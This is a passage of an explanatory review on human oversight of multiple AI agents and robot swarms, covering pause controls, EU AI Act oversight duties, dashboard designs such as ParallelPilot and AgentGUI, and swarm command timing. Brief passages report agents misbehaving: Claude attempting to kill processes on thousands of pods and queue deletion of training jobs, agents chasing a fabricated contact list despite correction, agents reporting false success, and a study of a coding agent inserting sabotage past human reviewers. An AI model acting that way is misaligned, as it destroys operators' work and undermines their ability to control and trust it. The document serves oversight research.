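The designer can also limit how fast agents generate work for the operator. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or bring in more reviewers. In the example with 800 requests, the operator could properly check 180 a day, or four or five from each of the forty agents. That would be a severe restriction unless most of the agents' work needed no approval.

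A *staged launch* limits how many agents a fault can reach before someone sees it. If the operator gives new software to two of the forty drones and waits a day, a fault that appears within the day affects only those two. This works less well for faults caused by interactions between agents. Reid and colleagues note that agents can pass their individual tests and still fail as a group, and that such failures often take time to develop. They therefore recommend testing the whole system in a sandbox, starting with few agents and few permitted actions, and expanding slowly.

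A safe default protects against an operator who does not answer. A coding agent can usually wait, but a fixed-wing drone might circle while it waits, then land at a site chosen before the flight when its charge runs low. Claude Code's automated mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the process instead.

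Making actions reversible gives the operator more time to correct mistakes. If deleted customer records remain recoverable for 30 days, the operator can restore them when a customer complains within that time. Fewer actions then need a person's approval beforehand. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, although Claude classified the actions and could not always see what they led to. If the forty coding agents took 10,000 actions a day and the same share applied, 80 would be irreversible. At two minutes each, the operator could check all of them in 160 minutes.

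Somebody still has to find the mistake within the 30 days. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, and they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

### Pausing the whole group

A single control that pauses every agent lets the operator decide and act faster, because the operator does not have to work out which agent is at fault or stop agents one by one. If each command takes five seconds, stopping forty agents separately takes 200 seconds, while pausing them all at once takes five.

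The pause has to reach agents that other agents have started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent pass a shutdown on to all the agents beneath it, and that human reviewers have the authority to revoke access to tools and roll back actions. Letting reviewers give advice is not enough. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event in mid-2025 when one of them invented a contact list of 93 people. People repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but they searched for it over four days, spending more than eight hours each, until a person stepped in to end the search.

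### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. High-risk systems include some used in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and some AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

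As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

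These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products under EU safety law, they will now apply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, many agents may fall outside Article 14. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. Article 14 sets no maximum number of agents per person and no response time, but it requires oversight to be effective. A sceptic could argue that a stop button fails that test if the harm is complete before anyone can press it.

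### Dangers that nobody foresaw

A limit works only if somebody thought to set it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem for agents, because developers build them to be flexible and nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail.

One reply is that a limit can block the effect of a problem even if nobody anticipated the cause. A no-fly boundary can keep a drone away from the airport whether the cause is wind, a bad order or a planning error. Such limits are harder to set for software, where the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the user wanted. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its check had missed and found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change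 has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Limits on single actions may also miss the gradual failures that Foster describes.

A limit that is too tight for the job can protect less than a looser one that people leave in place. If the designer forbids everything that is not explicitly allowed, the limit will cover many unforeseen dangers, but it will also block useful actions that nobody foresaw, and each exception will need approval. The operator would then be back to answering hundreds of requests, and people who get tired of requests tend to remove the limits. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a program can do.

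For the most serious actions, the designer can make the limit harder to remove. Claude Code's automated mode, for instance, never approves sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible director could not authorise such agents without measures that limit their authority and let someone revoke it. Revocation helps with dangers that nobody foresaw, but unlike a limit set in advance, it depends on someone noticing them.

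### When stopping does harm

Pausing agents is safe only if they can stop without causing harm. If an agent transferring money stops after taking it from one account but before adding it to another, the money is missing from both. Forty drones that all land at once may come down in traffic, and driverless taxis that stop where they are can block a street.

During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. An emergency control that killed every process in a group could do similar damage, even if the operator had a good reason to use it.

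The designer has to decide before launch what "stopped" means for each kind of agent. An agent making a transfer could finish or undo it before pausing. If that takes 20 seconds, the intervention window has to allow for the delay. An agent that is leaking data may instead need its network connection cut immediately. Each drone could have its own landing site, so that a group-wide stop order does not send them all to the same field.

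A pause that is easy to reverse also makes it easier to act on a doubtful warning. The staff on call will want strong evidence before stopping an evaluation if that destroys a week's work, but much weaker evidence will do if they can resume it an hour later with nothing lost. A staged launch, when only two of the forty drones are in the air, is the time to find out how much a pause would disrupt.

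## How much of the group must the operator see?

Even an easily reversed pause is useful only if somebody sees a reason to use it. Limits set before launch don't handle every problem, and the operator depends on the display to notice and understand the rest. Designers disagree about how much the display should show. A summary of the group, such as its centre or overall progress, is quick to read but may hide a failing agent or a split in the group. Showing every agent hides less, but the operator may not be able to read the display in time.

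If an operator needs one second to check each drone, checking forty takes 40 seconds. In the example of the drift toward an airport, the operator had 50 seconds to notice the problem, which is just enough to check all forty once if they had nothing else to do, but too little to check a hundred. A summary takes the same time to read however large the group is, but it helps only if the drift changes what it shows.

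### What an average hides

If twenty robots in a corridor are all at the 50-metre mark, their mean position is 50 metres. If ten of them move to 0 and ten to 100, the mean is still 50, although no robot is anywhere near it. An operator who sees only the mean position would not see that the group had split. Adding the standard deviation, which measures how far the robots typically are from their mean, would reveal the split, because it rises from 0 to 50 metres.

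Spread can mislead too. Twenty robots spaced evenly from −32 to 132 metres also have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. They form a line with less than 9 metres between neighbours, while the split group has a 100-metre gap in the middle. If the robots' radios reach 20 metres, messages can travel the length of the line but can't cross the gap in the split group. To tell the two formations apart, the operator needs another number, such as the largest gap or the count of connected groups.

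A single stray drone is harder to find in a summary of the group. Suppose forty drones have a standard deviation of 200 metres along one direction, and one of them ends up 500 metres from the centre of the others. The centre of the group moves 12.5 metres and the standard deviation rises to about 212 metres. If thirty-nine drones fly north and one flies west, the average heading shifts by only about 1.5 degrees.

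Showing every drone might not reveal the problem either. The drone with the faulty compass may be flying west while its compass reads north, the same heading the other drones report. The operator could then read all forty headings and find nothing wrong. The drone's satellite positions, however, would show it moving west. Extra detail helps here only if it includes a measurement that the fault has not corrupted.

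### Steering with less information

People can do some tasks well with very little information about the group. *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012) tested how much information an operator needs to guide a swarm. The robots' only behaviour was to agree on a direction and travel together. The operator chose points for them to travel to, and had to find hidden targets and work out which region each one was in.

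In their survey, Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment that compared three levels of bandwidth between a robot swarm and its operator. At the lowest level, the operator received one robot's position at each step. At the middle level, the robots worked out the swarm's centre and average heading among themselves and sent only those. At the highest, every robot sent its position at every step. People performed poorly at the lowest level, but their performance did not differ significantly between the other two.

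The middle display seems to have included the swarm's spread as well. Kolling and colleagues mention the standard deviation of positions in another passage, and *Connectivity differences between human operators of swarms*, which compares the same three levels, lists the centre and the spread. A display of only the centre and average heading could look the same for a compact swarm and a divided one.

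Averaging may even have helped, because the robots' estimates of their own positions contained errors, and random errors partly cancel in an average. If 25 robots' estimates are each off by about 10 metres, their calculated centre is typically off by only about 2 metres.

The result applies to guiding a group that travels together. Operators did not have to find a faulty robot or send part of the swarm elsewhere, tasks that a display of individual robots would seem to suit best. Failing to find a difference also does not prove that the two displays were equally good. The poor results at the lowest level cannot be attributed entirely to what the operator saw, because that condition also restricted communication among the robots. Hussein and colleagues cite Nunnally's work as evidence that performance suffers when information about the swarm is lacking. That reading fits the comparison with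 a single robot's position, but it does not justify showing every robot's position.

People can also read a display of individuals as a single shape. In an online experiment described in *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017), people used between 1 and 500 simulated particles to push a large hexagon through an S-shaped maze. The total force was the same for every swarm size. People were fastest with about 130 particles, and times rose only gradually with larger swarms. Nobody can follow 500 particles individually, so people presumably watched the swarm as a whole. Drawing every agent need not overload the operator if the task depends only on where the swarm is.

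*Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites simulations by Brown which suggest that people manage a collective's overall state significantly better than they manage its individual members. It also cites research in which performance dropped once people controlled more than six or seven objects individually. Both findings concern control as well as display, so they do not show that an operator who commands the group as a whole should see only its overall state.

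The summary does not have to use data from every robot. Kolling and colleagues cite work showing that the turning rates of a small sample of robots, and how crowded their surroundings are, can be enough to tell whether a swarm is flocking in one direction or circling. An interface could therefore display the word "circling" after receiving data from a few robots, which would save bandwidth and spare the operator from having to recognise the pattern in moving dots. But a small sample will usually miss a single faulty robot. If one of forty drones has a bad compass, a random sample of five has a one-in-eight chance of including it.

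### Signals that reach an operator who is looking elsewhere

An operator can miss even a good summary while dealing with something else. Sound and touch can help because they do not depend on where the operator is looking. Kolling and colleagues describe a study in which 16 people supervised a simulated swarm protecting a convoy. The interface gave feedback about the swarm's speed, strength, capability and dispersion by sight, sound, touch or some combination. People responded faster when the feedback used more than one sense.

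The participants were young Marines responding to a small set of prepared signals. Their response times are some evidence of how well operators notice signals, but little evidence of how well they diagnose a fault without a prepared signal. A vibration that means "the swarm is too spread out" could alert an operator who is reading a map, but the operator would still have to find out whether the cause was wind, a bad order or a broken radio.

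This kind of feedback also works best when it summarizes the whole swarm. The operator can monitor the same four signals whether the swarm has ten robots or a hundred. If each robot instead sent its own alert every ten minutes, a hundred robots would interrupt the operator every six seconds on average.

### Individuals or the collective

Roundtree, Adams and colleagues compared the two kinds of display in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020). One display showed every member of a collective, and the other showed only an abstract picture of the whole. Each operator worked with a collective on a series of *best-of-n* decisions, in which the group must choose the best of several options.

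Teams performed better with the abstract display, and differences in ability mattered less, so operators achieved fairly similar results. This helps organisations that cannot choose their operators from a large pool. It is less clear that operators understood the collective better, because the researchers concluded that they needed further measures of comprehension and interface use.

A display of the whole group suits this task. Suppose 200 robots are choosing among four sites. An operator who sees them individually has to estimate how many support each site and whether the numbers are rising. A collective display can show that 45% support site B. The operator needs that figure to decide whether to intervene, and it hardly matters which robots make up the 45%.

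Results from other tasks are mixed. According to *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020), people did worse with abstract displays when they had to move a group to a place or steer it away from something, with or without obstacles. Abstract displays did as well or better when people had to perceive the structure of a biological collective, and when bandwidth varied.

One explanation is that steering depends on the edges of the group, while choosing among sites depends on totals. An outline of the group may clear a wall when one of the robots does not, and an icon at the centre gives even less warning. But the tasks came from different experiments with different displays, so this explanation still needs a test in which the same people do both tasks with the same pair of displays.

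Designers can add information to a collective display without drawing every member. In one system reviewed in the same paper, a single icon showed a group's power level, task type and number of members. The paper also suggests repeating important information in a separate window. But a group icon that shows an average charge of 60% could mean ten drones at 60%, or six at 100% and four with almost no charge left. The lowest charge in the group would be more useful to an operator deciding whether to recall the drones.

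A display can also keep every member visible and mark the exceptions. Wattearachchi and colleagues tested a tablet interface that showed all twenty robots on a map, with active ones in dark blue, trapped ones in yellow and disabled ones in light blue. The operator could find a trapped robot by its colour, without reading the other robots' details, and swipe near it to free it. The swipe pushed every robot within a certain distance, because the designers thought it would be too hard to select one robot in a crowd. The operator could therefore see which robot was trapped but could not always free it without moving its neighbours.

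The colours make detection easy only for conditions the software recognises. Wattearachchi and colleagues also paused the simulation to ask people what was happening, and found that perceiving the current state and projecting the next one were both key to performance. A yellow dot helps with perception. To help with projection, the display could also mark still-active robots that will enter a hazard within ten seconds. Since every person used the same interface, the study cannot establish whether showing all twenty robots was better than showing a summary.

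### Reading what coding agents are doing

A coding agent's state consists of its task, what it has tried, which files it has changed and whether the result is any good. The agent has no position to average, and much of its state is text, which takes longer to read than a map.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. An adult reads about 5.3 tokens a second. While it is writing, one agent therefore produces text six to nine times as fast as a person can read it, and three agents writing at once produce it about 19 to 26 times as fast. Agents also wait for tests and other programs, so the gap is smaller over a whole day, but a person still cannot supervise several agents by reading everything they write.

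To find out what developers do instead, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly ran several agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at a time. Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. Five of those ten split the main screen between sessions, which made the windows so small that fine detail was easy to miss. The other four developers gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Whatever the arrangement, people often missed an update when they turned away, even briefly.

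Developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked for clarification, hit an error, or took unexpectedly long. Requests for clarification and errors needed immediate attention, but developers missed these most often. A developer might return to a session and find that the agent had stopped to ask a question some time ago. Cummings and Mitchell found the same problem with simulated aircraft.

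The people interviewed also had trouble remembering what each agent was for. After concentrating on another agent, one engineering manager could not remember what he or she had told the first. Seven people kept text files of decisions and results, which they could read themselves or give to an agent at the start of its next session. The engineering manager also checked, as when running a team, both whether an agent was making progress and whether its approach made sense, which takes more than a status light to judge.

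### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to support these practices. It runs alongside a developer's usual tools, and developers still control each agent through text in its own terminal window.

The developer first pastes in a set of *tickets*, which are written requests for changes such as a new feature or a bug fix. A language model looks for tickets that would change the same file or that depend on another ticket's result, then proposes a plan for which agent should do what, and in which order. In the paper's example, two tickets would change the file that handles support requests, so the plan gives them to one agent in sequence. The developer can rearrange the plan before starting any agents. The plan prevents some conflicts between agents, so the operator has less to notice later.

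While the agents work, a logging program keeps three versions of each session. The raw record contains the full activity and conversation, a medium-length summary lists the changes, decisions and reported results, and the shortest version describes current progress in a line or so. A developer can read the shortest version for each agent most of the time and open a longer one when something seems wrong.

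The dashboard shows a card for each task under the headings "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". The card for a running task is blue. If the agent needs help, the card turns yellow and blinks, and the agent's question appears beside it. When the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to inspect the result. A button on the card opens the agent's terminal. The dashboard refreshes about every two and a half seconds, so most of the delay before a person notices a problem should come from the person or from the language model that looks for signs of trouble.

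#### What improved

Sixteen developers each did one small project with ParallelPilot and another without it. Without it, they used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on a computer the researchers supplied. Each project had six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Long and colleagues varied the order of the conditions and projects, and compared each developer's results under the two conditions.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
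|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

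The last five rows are people's own ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The gains in speed, in the number of agents and in the first two ratings were statistically significant, but the last two differences were not. Ratings for knowing what each agent was working on improved less than ratings for knowing the overall progress, and their improvement narrowly missed significance after Long and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

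With ParallelPilot, people were much more confident that they would notice a finished or stuck agent, and they had a much clearer picture of the whole group. They were barely more confident that they could correct an agent. This is what one would expect from a summary. Nine of the 16 participants said that neither condition made the agents' output easier to verify, four preferred ParallelPilot for this, and three preferred working without it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the improvement in noticing.

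Several people thought the dashboard had reduced their understanding somewhat. Normally, they had to remind themselves what each agent was doing whenever they switched between sessions, but they did this less once the dashboard tracked the agents for them. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another was less inclined to ask an agent further questions and inspect its work deeply. Endsley and Kiris suspected that automated navigation had a similar effect.

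#### What the study left out

Nobody in the study had to review code or merge it into a larger project. Long and colleagues checked the recordings and the code to confirm that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change, but they did not measure how well people verified or understood the work.

Review could use up the time that ParallelPilot saves. Developers completed a ticket about every 2.2 minutes with ParallelPilot and about every 3.7 minutes without it. If a proper review took three minutes, developers without ParallelPilot could barely keep up, with about 40 seconds per ticket left for everything else. Developers using ParallelPilot would receive finished work faster than they could check it.

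The short tasks probably made both conditions look easier than real work. After 20 minutes, a developer can still remember most of what each agent was asked to do, but not necessarily after a weekend. Fifteen of the 16 people rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so experts with their own systems might gain less. The limit of six tickets, however, may have hidden some of the gain. Fourteen people finished all six with ParallelPilot, compared with eight without it, and those who finished early had no more tickets to work on.

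The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the dashboard, because people received it together with a plan and a log, and watched a video about how to supervise several agents before using them. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, for instance by asking which tasks would change the same files. Good planning may explain much of the speedup, regardless of the display's design.

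The ratings also measure whether people thought they had noticed problems, not how quickly they noticed them. An agent waiting for an answer wastes a few minutes of a coding session. The study included no fault that people had to address by a deadline to prevent harm, so it cannot show whether ParallelPilot helped people act within the intervention window.

### Finding the evidence quickly

Once a yellow card has drawn the operator's attention, they still have to understand the problem. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this step with an interface that shows agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. The operator can open a desk to see that agent's run as a list of events that separates reasoning from actions, a timeline, a detailed technical log or a record of the commands the agent ran.

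Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong. In one task, an agent had trained a program to classify medical images. In the other, an agent had repeatedly revised the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions.

They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the older dashboard, or 38% less time. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the older dashboard, although one person's score of 50% on the latter accounts for part of that difference. People were faster with AgentGUI on all five types of question, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions about output files (74 seconds less) and the use of time (59 seconds less).

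ParallelPilot's 63% gain and AgentGUI's 38% saving cannot be compared directly because the studies tested different parts of the operator's job. ParallelPilot's users supervised live agents and completed more work. AgentGUI's users inspected finished runs, which they could not affect, to answer a list of questions that came with guidance on where to look. An operator supervising live agents first has to think of the right question, and may not know that anything is wrong.

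Ninety seconds is also a long time when the operator has many agents, because answering one question about each of forty agents would take an hour. The typical turn that Anthropic measured in Claude Code lasted half as long as that ninety seconds, so an agent could often finish what it was doing before the operator had worked out whether it should have started. But ninety seconds is acceptable for a mistake in code that nobody will release until the next day.

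### A summary with a way back to the details

Long and colleagues conclude that designers should give people an overview and a quick way to reach the code, decisions and evidence behind it. They call this return to the details *re-engagement*. The proposal seems like a compromise, and simple arithmetic shows what it could achieve.

Suppose ten of forty coding agents develop faults at the same moment. Inspecting an agent takes 90 seconds and always reveals a fault if there is one. The summary flags eight of the ten faulty agents and gives no false alarms.

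| How the operator works | Faults found in 15 minutes | Faults found in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects all agents in random order | 2.5 on average | 10 |
| Inspects only the marked agents | 8 | 8 |
| Inspects marked agents first, then the rest | 8.1 on average | 10 |

If the faults become harmful after 15 minutes, the summary is far more useful than a complete inspection, which the operator cannot finish in time. If they become harmful after an hour, an operator who relies on the summary alone will miss two faults that there was time to find. Inspecting the marked agents first and then the others works well in both cases.

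False alarms reduce the advantage. If the summary also marked twelve healthy agents, the operator would have twenty to inspect and could reach only ten in 15 minutes. On average, the operator would find four faults instead of eight. Four is still better than 2.5, but a few more false alarms would remove much of the remaining benefit.

The bottom row of the table also assumes that the operator keeps checking agents after dealing with the last marked one. This is the proposal's weak point, because a dashboard with no marked agents gives the operator a reason to stop. ParallelPilot already had a button leading to each terminal, a medium-length summary and the full records, but people's sense of control did not improve significantly. Some were less inclined to look closely when the plan seemed to be on track. The study does not fairly test whether a quick route to the details helps people catch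 errors, since participants did not have to review the code, but it shows that providing one does not guarantee that people will feel more in control.

People may also see a warning without examining what it refers to, as happens with approval fatigue. Long and colleagues cite a study in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage. Ninety-four per cent failed to detect it, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitoring program gave an explicit warning. People said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

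The summary can also be wrong because the agent is wrong about its own work. In ParallelPilot, a language model writes the summaries from the agents' records. If an agent misunderstood a ticket and then reported success, an accurate summary of its record would also report success, and the developer would see a green card. Reading more of the agent's own account may not help. The developer needs independent evidence, such as the result of a test written before the agent began or the behaviour of the finished program.

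Software can supply some of that evidence. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into requirements and checks the agent's record and files against each one. If any requirement hasn't been met, the manager sends the agent back to work with an explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested it on agents that had to produce 15 files from a set of simulated patient records, with 50 runs for each of four models. One check raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 92% to 98% for the largest.

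The small model often tried to save files where its sandbox did not allow it, so some of its work was missing until the manager pointed this out. A status card based on the agent's claim to have finished could easily hide that error, but checking the folder reveals it. The scoring checked only that the files existed, so a file full of wrong figures would have counted as complete. The result is therefore evidence only about catching missing work.

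How the operator reaches the evidence should probably depend on the task. Long and colleagues argue that changing a database's structure and correcting a typo in code should have different defaults. A green card and a passed test may be enough for the typo. For the database, the interface could open the proposed change itself and keep the card from turning green until the developer had examined it. This removes the choice of whether to look at the changes that would be hardest to undo. It would work only for a few tasks, because developers who had to open forty such changes a day would probably start closing them unread.

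The same principle would help the drone operator. The main display could show the group's centre, spread and number of connected parts, along with any drone whose satellite track does not match its orders. Selecting that drone would show its intended route, actual route and compass reading on one map. An operator who saw the actual route bending west while the compass read north could recognise the fault without searching a log.

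### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies planted faults with known deadlines and compared a summary display, a fully detailed display and a combination of the two. An experiment that did so could give every operator the same agents and tasks and change only the display. The plan would also have to be the same, so that better planning was not mistaken for better monitoring.

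Some of the faults should be visible in the summary, such as an agent that stops with an error. Others should leave it almost unchanged, such as one drone flying the wrong way, or a coding agent that reports success after solving the wrong problem. Using only one kind would bias the comparison, towards the summary if the faults are visible and towards full detail if they are hidden. The experimenters should also vary the time available, from perhaps 30 seconds to an hour, and the number of agents, since full detail may be better with five agents but useless with forty.

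The main result should be the share of faults that people corrected before the faults caused harm. The experimenters should record separately when each person first looked at the faulty agent, when they identified the cause and when they gave a correct order. Otherwise, a display that helped people notice faults sooner but understand them later could look the same as one that did neither. The experimenters should also count the healthy agents that people stopped by mistake and check the quality of the finished work.

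Keeping faults rare would mean the experiment needs more people. Suppose one display lets people correct 60% of faults and another lets them correct 80%. The experimenters would need about 80 independent faults per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could give 16 people five faults each, but people who keep finding faults tend to stay alert. Giving each person one fault in a long session would be closer to ordinary supervision and would take about 80 people per display. That is feasible, since Anthropic hired more than a thousand testers for its study of permission requests.

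The combined display would be a good compromise if people using it corrected as many visible faults as those with the summary and as many hidden faults as those with full detail. But they might catch the visible faults and seldom open the records of agents marked as healthy. In that case, making those records faster to open would not help much, and a better design to test next would periodically open a healthy-looking agent's work and ask the operator a specific question about it.

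## Does stepping in sooner always help?

A swarm that is still responding to one order can do worse if the operator immediately gives it another, even a correct one. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, call this property *neglect benevolence*, meaning that a command works better if the operator waits before giving it. Researchers who time how quickly people correct a fault assume that quicker is better. Fan-out formulas rest on the same assumption, because in them an agent's performance falls from the moment the operator turns away. The assumption is reasonable for a robot stuck behind a rock, but it can be wrong for a swarm.

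### A swarm that is still settling

In that paper's simulated swarm, an early order can do damage. Forty robots search an open field, and the operator steers them by broadcasting a heading. Each robot misjudges its own orientation by a random amount, so at first they set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot turns to the average heading of itself and its neighbours within 4 metres, and the errors gradually cancel out.

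Until the robots agree on a heading, they move apart. They travel at half a metre per second, so two neighbours that start 2 metres apart and leave at right angles can be out of each other's range in about three seconds. Each new heading brings the errors back, and the averaging starts again. If the operator keeps sending headings faster than the robots can agree on them, parts of the swarm drift out of range and stop taking part in the averaging. Kolling and colleagues add that slow coordination, sensing errors and outside disturbances make such splits more likely.

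The operator can also order the robots to keep between 1.5 and 3 metres from their neighbours. This holds the swarm together, but the order can come too early. The robots estimate their neighbours' headings by watching them move, and movements that only restore the spacing make those estimates less accurate.

Hussein and colleagues note that a swarm normally makes decisions orders of magnitude faster than a person. But the swarm needs many decisions in a row to reach agreement, so an operator can easily have a second order ready before the swarm has finished with the first.

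#### Finding the best moment

Suppose a swarm is partway through one manoeuvre when the operator decides on another. The figures here are illustrative.

| Wait before the new command | Further time to settle | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 35 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 seconds |

Of the three delays, waiting 10 seconds gives the shortest total time. The first 10 seconds of waiting shorten the settling time by 25 seconds, but the next 10 shorten it by only 5. Waiting helps as long as each extra second shortens the settling time by more than a second.

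*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) lists the parts of the definition: the rules by which the swarm moves, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, one command from the operator, and the state the operator wants. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state makes performance worse. The system has neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

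Nagavalli and colleagues proved that such states exist for a class of linear systems. Sycara, a co-author, states the result more broadly, for all stable linear time-invariant systems. In such a system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current conditions and the inputs, with constant weights, and the system settles down if left alone.

An example shows why waiting can help even in such a simple system. A swarm is spreading out from a spacing of 2 metres to one of 12. The difference between the current and target spacing shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a second, so after t seconds it is the original difference multiplied by e^(−0.1t). Just as the robots start, the operator decides that 6 metres would be better, give or take 10 centimetres.

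If the operator gives the new command at once, the spacing takes 10 × ln(40), or about 37 seconds, to grow from 2 metres to within 0.1 metres of the 6-metre target. If the operator waits, the old command, which has a target of 12 metres, brings the spacing to 5.9 metres in 10 × ln(10/6.1), or about 5 seconds, because the robots move faster toward a distant goal than toward a near one. If the operator gives the new command at that moment, the spacing is already within 0.1 metres of its target. But the timing has to be right. After 10 seconds the spacing is already 8.3 metres, and coming back takes another 31 seconds, for a total of 41 seconds, which is longer than if the operator had not waited.

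Finding the best time to give a swarm a new command means predicting its path under the old command and working out how long it would take to reach the new goal from each point on that path. Nagavalli and colleagues provide an algorithm for this. In one of Sycara's examples, with robots changing formation in a room, a command after 10.0 seconds came too early and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed. Sycara also reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits. Thome, a student working with the group, applied the approach to TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots.

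The calculation needs a correct model of the swarm, its current state and the new goal. The proof also assumes fixed weights, which suits robots that always listen to the same neighbours. When robots move in and out of range of each other, the weights change, and obstacles add further complications. Proving that waiting helps in some states also doesn't establish that the swarm is in one of them now.

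#### When the operator sees the swarm late

Distance or a poor radio link can force the operator to wait. Walker and colleagues tested this with 21 people, who each guided the 40 robots in a search for 40 targets under three conditions. Signals travelled instantly in one condition. In the other two, they took 10 seconds each way, so people saw the first effect of an order 20 seconds after giving it. By the time an order arrived, a robot could be 10 metres from where the screen had shown it.

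One of the delayed conditions included a *predictive display*, which drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be when a new order could take effect. The software calculated this position by extending the robot's current heading and speed. The prediction stopped where any order already on its way would arrive, so it did not show how the swarm would respond to that order.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
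|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of target-rich areas (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is a graph-theory measure that is zero when a group has split and rises as its members gain links. It matters because a target in the search counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once.

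The delay cut the number of targets found by 16%. With the predictive display, neither the number of targets found nor the coverage differed significantly from the no-delay results. Walker and colleagues conclude that prediction removes the effect of the delay, but they don't report a direct test of delayed performance with the display against delayed performance without it, which would be the best evidence.

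The paper also claims support for neglect benevolence, because people facing a delay gave fewer orders and kept the swarm better connected. That is good evidence that waiting preserves cohesion, but not that it improves the search, since people without a delay gave the most orders and found the most targets. The survey by Kolling and colleagues reports that frequent commands lowered performance, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The delay also left operators with outdated information, which could easily have cancelled any benefit from waiting. A cleaner test would give people current information and make them wait between orders. The condition with prediction comes closest to this, and people in it gave about a third fewer orders than those without a delay and found nearly as many targets.

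People also differed in how often they gave the order to keep spacing. Those who gave it after most headings covered more ground but steered less accurately, while those who seldom gave it let more of their headings settle. Both groups found similar numbers of targets, so neither approach was clearly better in this task.

*Controlling the Swarm* (Yu, 2026) adds some support from a simulation without a human operator. Steering leaders in bursts did better than steering them continuously at the main settings tested. However, the formulation penalises steering effort, which favours bursts from the outset, and Yu says the manuscript is not yet ready for peer review.

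#### Judging the moment by eye

A computer can calculate the best moment to step in only if it has been given the new goal, and often the operator has only just thought of it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) therefore tested whether people can judge the moment themselves. While a swarm was moving into one formation, participants chose when to redirect it into another. They learned to approximate the calculated optimum.

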